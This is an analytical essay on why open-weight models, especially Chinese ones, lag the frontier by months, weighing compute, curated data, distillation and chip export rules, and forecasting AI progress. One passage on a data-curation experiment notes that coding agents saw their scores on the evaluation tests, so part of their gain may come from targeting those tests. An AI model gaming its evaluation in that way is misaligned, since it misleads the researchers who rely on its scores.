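Muse Spark Open, however, has only 42 billion active parameters, compared with K3's 104 billion. To use as much pretraining compute as Moonshot, Meta would have had to train on two and a half times as many tokens. Moonshot, supposedly the poorer lab, may well have used more compute to train its model. Meta also kept its best models closed. Lambert ranks its Muse Wonder models, unveiled the same week, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, at about the level of GPT-6 Astra. Meta got that close to the frontier just over a year after reorganising its AI work, as the compute explanation would predict for a company with its resources.

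Another of Lambert's comparisons, which places Meta's Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fits less well. If V4.1 Flash kept V4 Flash's 13 billion active parameters, Meta needed about three times as many to reach a similar level. Ho suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro also used compute inefficiently for their size. In July, Lambert also ranked Google behind Moonshot, despite Google's enormous cash flow.

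Compute alone is evidently not enough. But these comparisons can't show that the better labs do better because of their data, since the labs also differ in staff, design, distillation and how firmly they concentrate on one model. After visiting Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, Lambert credited much of its success to individual execution and the company's culture.

They also don't show that a lab can reach the top without a lot of compute. A week before The Decoder's article on K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. Early assessments put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SemiAnalysis's prediction held, though K3 came closer to the frontier than many people expected.

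### How much compute does Moonshot have?

Moonshot's success would be easier to explain if the company had more chips than outsiders know about. Semafor, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing K3. Epoch AI's study of Chinese AI job postings includes a Moonshot advertisement for someone to procure cloud computing. Chinese start-ups can rent from domestic companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to another Epoch AI analysis. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce substitutes in large numbers.

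Until November 2026, American law restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies much more tightly than renting them. Guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) required exporters to seek a licence for advanced chips meant for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a cloud provider based outside China could own the chips and sell these companies computing time, as Hess (2026) explains in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. In August, after K3's release, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies used such providers, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

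Some of the alleged access would have been illegal. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

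That second deal would have supplied only 256 chips, at the usual eight per server. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips of the same generation in just under four weeks, and with 256 it would have needed almost two years. K3 is much larger than Beam, so Moonshot must have had much larger sources of compute.

### The November 2026 rule as a test

The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of the rental route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was worth more than MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, though the contract may have covered a longer period.

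Moonshot reportedly expects slower releases if it loses all access to overseas chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) says the time between its major models could grow from six months to twelve or more. A twelve-month cycle would put Moonshot three months further behind the frontier on average, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. This is because the lag grows between releases, so its average exceeds the lag at release by half the length of the cycle, which is three months for a six-month cycle and six months for a twelve-month one.

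If compute is what keeps Chinese labs close to the frontier, they should now fall further behind, and better data should make up only part of the loss. But American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from either change. The News International describes the two measures as a joint squeeze. Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be more informative, because they all face similar barriers to distillation but relied on rented overseas chips to different degrees. If compute is the main constraint, the labs that lost the most compute should fall furthest behind.

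## What does this imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Extending a trend line is a poor way to forecast how far open-weight models will lag behind the frontier. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on a related index. Dborin had warned against relying on the line, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

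A trend line also can't show what happens when conditions change. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know why the lag is short. The table lists the effect on the lag that each explanation would imply if it were the main one.

| Main explanation | Closed labs restrict access | Chip supply tightens | Fresh web text runs short | AI automates research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated data | Little change | Grows a little, since curation takes less compute than training | Shrinks while labs share the same text, grows if they must buy data instead | Shrinks if any lab can run agents that curate data |
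| Copied outputs | Grows, perhaps to nine months for DeepSeek | Little direct change | Little change while labs still sell access to stronger models | Grows if labs keep their best models for internal use |
| Shared methods | Little change, unless labs also stop publishing and losing staff to rivals | Grows, since testing methods takes compute | Little change | Grows if the leaders keep new discoveries secret |
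| Compute | Little change | Grows most | Shrinks, since the leader gets less from its extra compute | Can shrink in months while the gap in ability widens |

These are inferences from how each mechanism works, and the real lag should respond like some mixture of the rows.

A shorter lag can hide a growing gap in ability, which is why the last entry may look contradictory. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns of new methods three months late. If each year efficiency improves tenfold and both labs' training compute quadruples, the follower is about nine months behind. If automated research raises the efficiency gain to a hundredfold a year, the lag falls to about seven months, because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. But the follower would need 32 times as much compute to match the leader, up from 18 times.

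### Running out of text

Patel and Han worry that progress in pretraining data could stall. Most of the corpora they compared are different selections from the same web crawl, and better filtering can only select from pages that already exist. At the rates in their small experiment, training efficiency would double about every 3.2 years from better recipes alone, instead of every 1.5 years from better recipes and data together.

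Synthetic data could prevent this, and Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it will fail. Liang's experiments also suggest that the pages older pipelines discarded still contain plenty of usable text.

Web text also matters less to the frontier than it used to. Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of frontier progress in only 18 months. Post-training depends on tasks and environments, which labs can keep making.

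Running out of web text could shorten followers' lag behind the leading labs at first, then lengthen it. A shortage should slow the leaders first, while followers catch up on the text the leaders have already used. The leaders would then have more reason to spend on experts and environments, which favours rich labs. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training is already moving out of reach for groups without a lot of funding, as pretraining did around the start of 2023.

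### Could data limits prevent an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which do the research faster, so progress accelerates. In a software intelligence explosion, the improvements would come from better algorithms and data, with roughly the same chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It considers three kinds of shortage.

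- **Quantity** means having too little of a familiar kind of data. Forethought expects no serious problem here, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.
- **Quality** means lacking better demonstrations of skills that the data already covers. Developers have so far improved quality by filtering human text or paying experts. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.
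- **Coverage** means lacking data about a skill altogether. Today's models understand the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of that material, so models may be worse at research on the new design than on the old one.

Forethought argues that the last two shortages lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

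The conclusion depends on that constant proportion. If the first advance took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives a reason to expect the proportion to stay constant, since no human literature exists for any new design, but nobody has measured the delay. Some evidence suggests it is small. Developers have already come close to the limit of human quality in several fields, and progress there may not have slowed.

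Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but it is less confident about when one could start. There are few records of researchers using good judgement to choose experiments, and if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work. Data should therefore carry more weight in a forecast of when AI will automate research than in a forecast of how fast research will go afterwards.

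Even an AI that excels at AI research would have to learn other jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation, recording their work for four months, would provide over 300 years of experience. It expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. This seems optimistic. Companies may refuse to share their records, as Forethought acknowledges, and some feedback can't be hurried. For example, a model that learns more efficiently from a three-year drug trial would still have to wait three years for the result.

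The evidence on a software intelligence explosion is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to flawed data and models. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain both emphasise how uncertain they are about where AI is heading.

### Can AI do the curating?

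If data drives progress, automation could soon speed it up. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that many past improvements in pretraining data look like work an automated researcher could do. Such a researcher could train models on different versions of a corpus, compare their scores and keep the best version.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with images and text. They asked coding agents to select 10,000 of 665,000 training examples for a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. An agent could inspect the examples, write a selection program, have the model trained on the selected examples and see the model's scores on eight tests. Each agent had ten attempts and couldn't change the model or the training recipe. An automatic check rejected selections that contained test questions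 and answers.

In the table, ARDS, ICONS and LESS are selection methods that human researchers designed. The agent is Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and its scores are averages over several sessions.

| Selection method | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random choice | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| ARDS | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS | 10,000 | 33.6 |
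| Agent, free to choose | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Agent, required to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
| ARDS | 100,000 | 34.1 |
| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 |
| Whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

Left to itself, the agent mostly made small adjustments, such as taking more examples from one source and fewer from another, and only 27% of its attempts tried a new kind of method. Letting it consult papers did not improve its best result. When Kang and colleagues required it to choose and adapt a published method in each attempt, the share of new approaches rose to 67%. Its best selection scored 34.9, higher than either human-designed method achieved with ten times as many examples. That selection excluded the examples the model predicted worst, which were probably noise, and favoured others it predicted badly.

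Stricter instructions sometimes lowered the agent's results. Its average fell to 32.9 when it had to justify every change with evidence from earlier runs. Average results kept improving with more attempts, up to 50.

These results are better evidence for Greenblatt's point about running the experiments than for agents having good research ideas. The agents' advantage over human methods is also smaller than it looks in the table. The agents saw their scores on the same tests that Kang and colleagues used to judge them, so part of their gain may come from targeting those tests. LESS, which takes about as much compute as ten agent attempts, did almost as well as the unguided agent. An agent's main advantage may be that it can move to a new task without a person redesigning the method. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.7, and they may explore more widely.

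Automated curation need not favour closed labs at first. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B averaged 33.2 on the same task and Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8, so a lab could run the whole process without access to Claude or GPT. But each attempt requires a training run, so at pretraining scale a lab with ten times as much compute can make ten times as many attempts.

### Progress without more compute

Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extend the past rate of efficiency gains into a period when computing power barely grows. Forethought explains that this could be a mistake because many past improvements depended on scale, so part of the measured progress came from the growth in compute. Forethought estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' work that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.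 Most of the gains behind the 13-month figure come from the switch to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues roughly halved their main estimate in a November revision, so the exact doubling times are doubtful.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens at all could depend on how much of past software progress needed growing compute. Researchers often summarise the returns to AI research with a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is 1.4 in the historical record but half of the gains needed growing compute, r is only 0.7 when compute is fixed. In its essay on data, Forethought accepts that this need for compute could plausibly block an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of compute.

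However, larger training runs may reveal improvements that are too small to notice today. If an explosion began after the largest runs had grown from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that nobody can detect now, and past rates would be a poor guide to how many.

Data curation weakens the case for a slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave out most gains from better data. Patel and Han's doubling time of 18 months applies to a fixed compute budget and includes no gains from the switch to Transformers. Filtering seems to lose value only as models grow, so this loss wouldn't matter if they stopped growing. If data contributes as much as that experiment suggests, progress could continue for some time without more compute, at least until the data runs out.

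The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Arcee used for Trinity Large. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a capped run would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today, so they also want to restrict research. Forethought argues that the cap would stay effective for longer if most improvements depend on scale. But a cap on FLOP doesn't limit data quality, and it would give developers a strong reason to improve it.

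Forethought is more doubtful about plans that let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. An improvement that makes a small run 2 times as efficient may make a huge one 100 times as efficient, and at that scale the gain from even a crude version would be easy to notice.

### How efficiently do people and models learn?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour. Labs train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel doubts that models have become much more efficient learners in recent years.

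He considers three objections:

- Evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model.
- People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, so this extra data can't be essential.
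- Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has more connections than any current model has parameters. Patel says that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

The last reply follows from DeepMind's Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it can reach the same loss with a larger data term, which means fewer tokens. For a model that divides its compute well between parameters and tokens, the reduction is

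(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With DeepMind's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this comes to about 8.5. But the formula describes loss on text, and a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in skill.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair, because people start new tasks with years of relevant experience. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already knows how objects move and what pedestrians do. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised version. The essay also estimates that a child's sensory experience, if converted to tokens as it would be for a multimodal model, may be as large as a frontier model's corpus.

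Steven Byrnes replied that no known algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, so the comparison exposes a real limitation. Like Patel, he points to people who are both deaf and blind. The essay accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The unfair comparisons probably explain part of the gap, but not why even a fully pretrained model needs so many expert examples to learn one more office skill.

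The dispute matters for the lag as well as for timelines. Byrnes guesses that a better algorithm could train human-level AI on a single gaming chip, in which case a lead in compute would matter little once the method leaked. The essay instead predicts that most of the fixes will need more compute than frontier labs use now, which would favour the richest labs.

In August 2025, Millidge moved slightly towards longer timelines because of the amount of expert data that labs buy. He reasoned that if labs have to cover human skills one at a time, their models still lack the core of general learning. Patel similarly described himself that December as moderately bearish in the short term and very bullish in the long term. He thought it made little sense to train models on so many separate skills if a human-like learner was close.

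Training models on one skill at a time can still bring rapid progress. GPT-6 Astra scored six times as high as GPT-5.5 on Amazon's very long tasks, and the two models came out within about six months of each other. Inefficient training can also be worth the money. If experts' examples for one skill cost $2.4 million and the model uses that skill in a billion sessions, the examples cost about a quarter of a cent per session. Patel makes the same general point, though he expects people in many jobs to keep facing problems that no training set covers. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

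Lambert replied to Patel that the focus on human-like learning distracts from what existing methods can do. He thinks nobody can say when a breakthrough in learning efficiency will come, or whether it will take an enormous investment, but he is certain that models built with current technology will transform the economy. Patel agreed that labs should keep scaling what works, but said the comparison with people shows what remains to be solved. The two positions are compatible, because models that need a lot of data could change most office work and still take a long time to master an unfamiliar job.

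### Data from real use

Lambert forecasts in Interconnects that closed labs will gain a lasting advantage from their customers. When somebody asks a coding agent to fix a program, the request is a realistic task, and the person's response shows whether the agent succeeded. A lab could use such sessions to design better training environments, or reward the model directly for work that users accept. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate.

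Closed labs have far more of this data. A study reported by MIT Sloan examined five months of activity on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. Closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, even though the service attracts people who are willing to use open-weight models. Publishing weights also reduces the data a developer collects. Moonshot can't see what happens when a company runs Kimi on its own machines, and a hosting company such as Fireworks doesn't have to share its customers' sessions.

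*How far behind are open models?* suggests that feedback from business customers already makes closed models better at real work than private benchmarks show. Kimi K3.1 Pro has high test scores but ranks lower on Agent Arena, which fits this view but could also be explained by benchmark targeting.

Privacy is the main obstacle to Lambert's forecast. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Labs may therefore be unable to train on the most valuable sessions they host. Interconnects also puts the gap at a steady six months or so, which suggests the advantage hasn't yet widened the lead.

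Funding could change this sooner than user data does. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to start having trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. If the lag is longer in mid-2027, funding trouble could therefore be one cause, along with the chip rule and the measures against distillation.

### Limiting access to a few developers

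Some safety policies try to limit who can use dangerous AI abilities. A closed lab might offer a model that is very good at finding software flaws only to trusted organisations, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers get a similar model. This works only until open-weight models catch up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* implies that defenders would have about half a year, or somewhat longer if the lab gave them access during private testing.

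Lags measured from public releases may increasingly understate the real gap between open and closed models. Lambert (2026), in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, expects closed labs to delay selling their best models through APIs, partly to prevent distillation.

Governments can lengthen the lag only by acting on its causes. Identity checks and limits on API use help if labs depend on outputs copied from frontier models, and chip controls help if labs depend on compute. Neither approach does much to stop labs from using published methods or a good private corpus. Governments could ask researchers to stop publishing curation methods, but Marin's and Nvidia's pipelines are already public.

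Banning open-weight models would be more direct. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert considers bans unworkable, because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI on a large scale. If the United States banned such models, another country could train and publish one, and Americans would use it with less oversight. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement between governments, since only a handful of developers currently publish models near the frontier.

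When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some commentators argued that defences would not be ready before somebody published an equivalent model. Lambert objected that they were conflating too many unknowns. Restricting access also has risks. In his lecture on open models, he lists concentration of power among the reasons people want open weights, since restrictions leave a few companies in control of a very powerful technology.

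Faster research would make the same amount of warning less useful. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves about 3.2 times in six months, but at a hundredfold a year it improves 10 times. Defenders would have stronger models to help them, but they would have to prepare for a much larger jump in six months.
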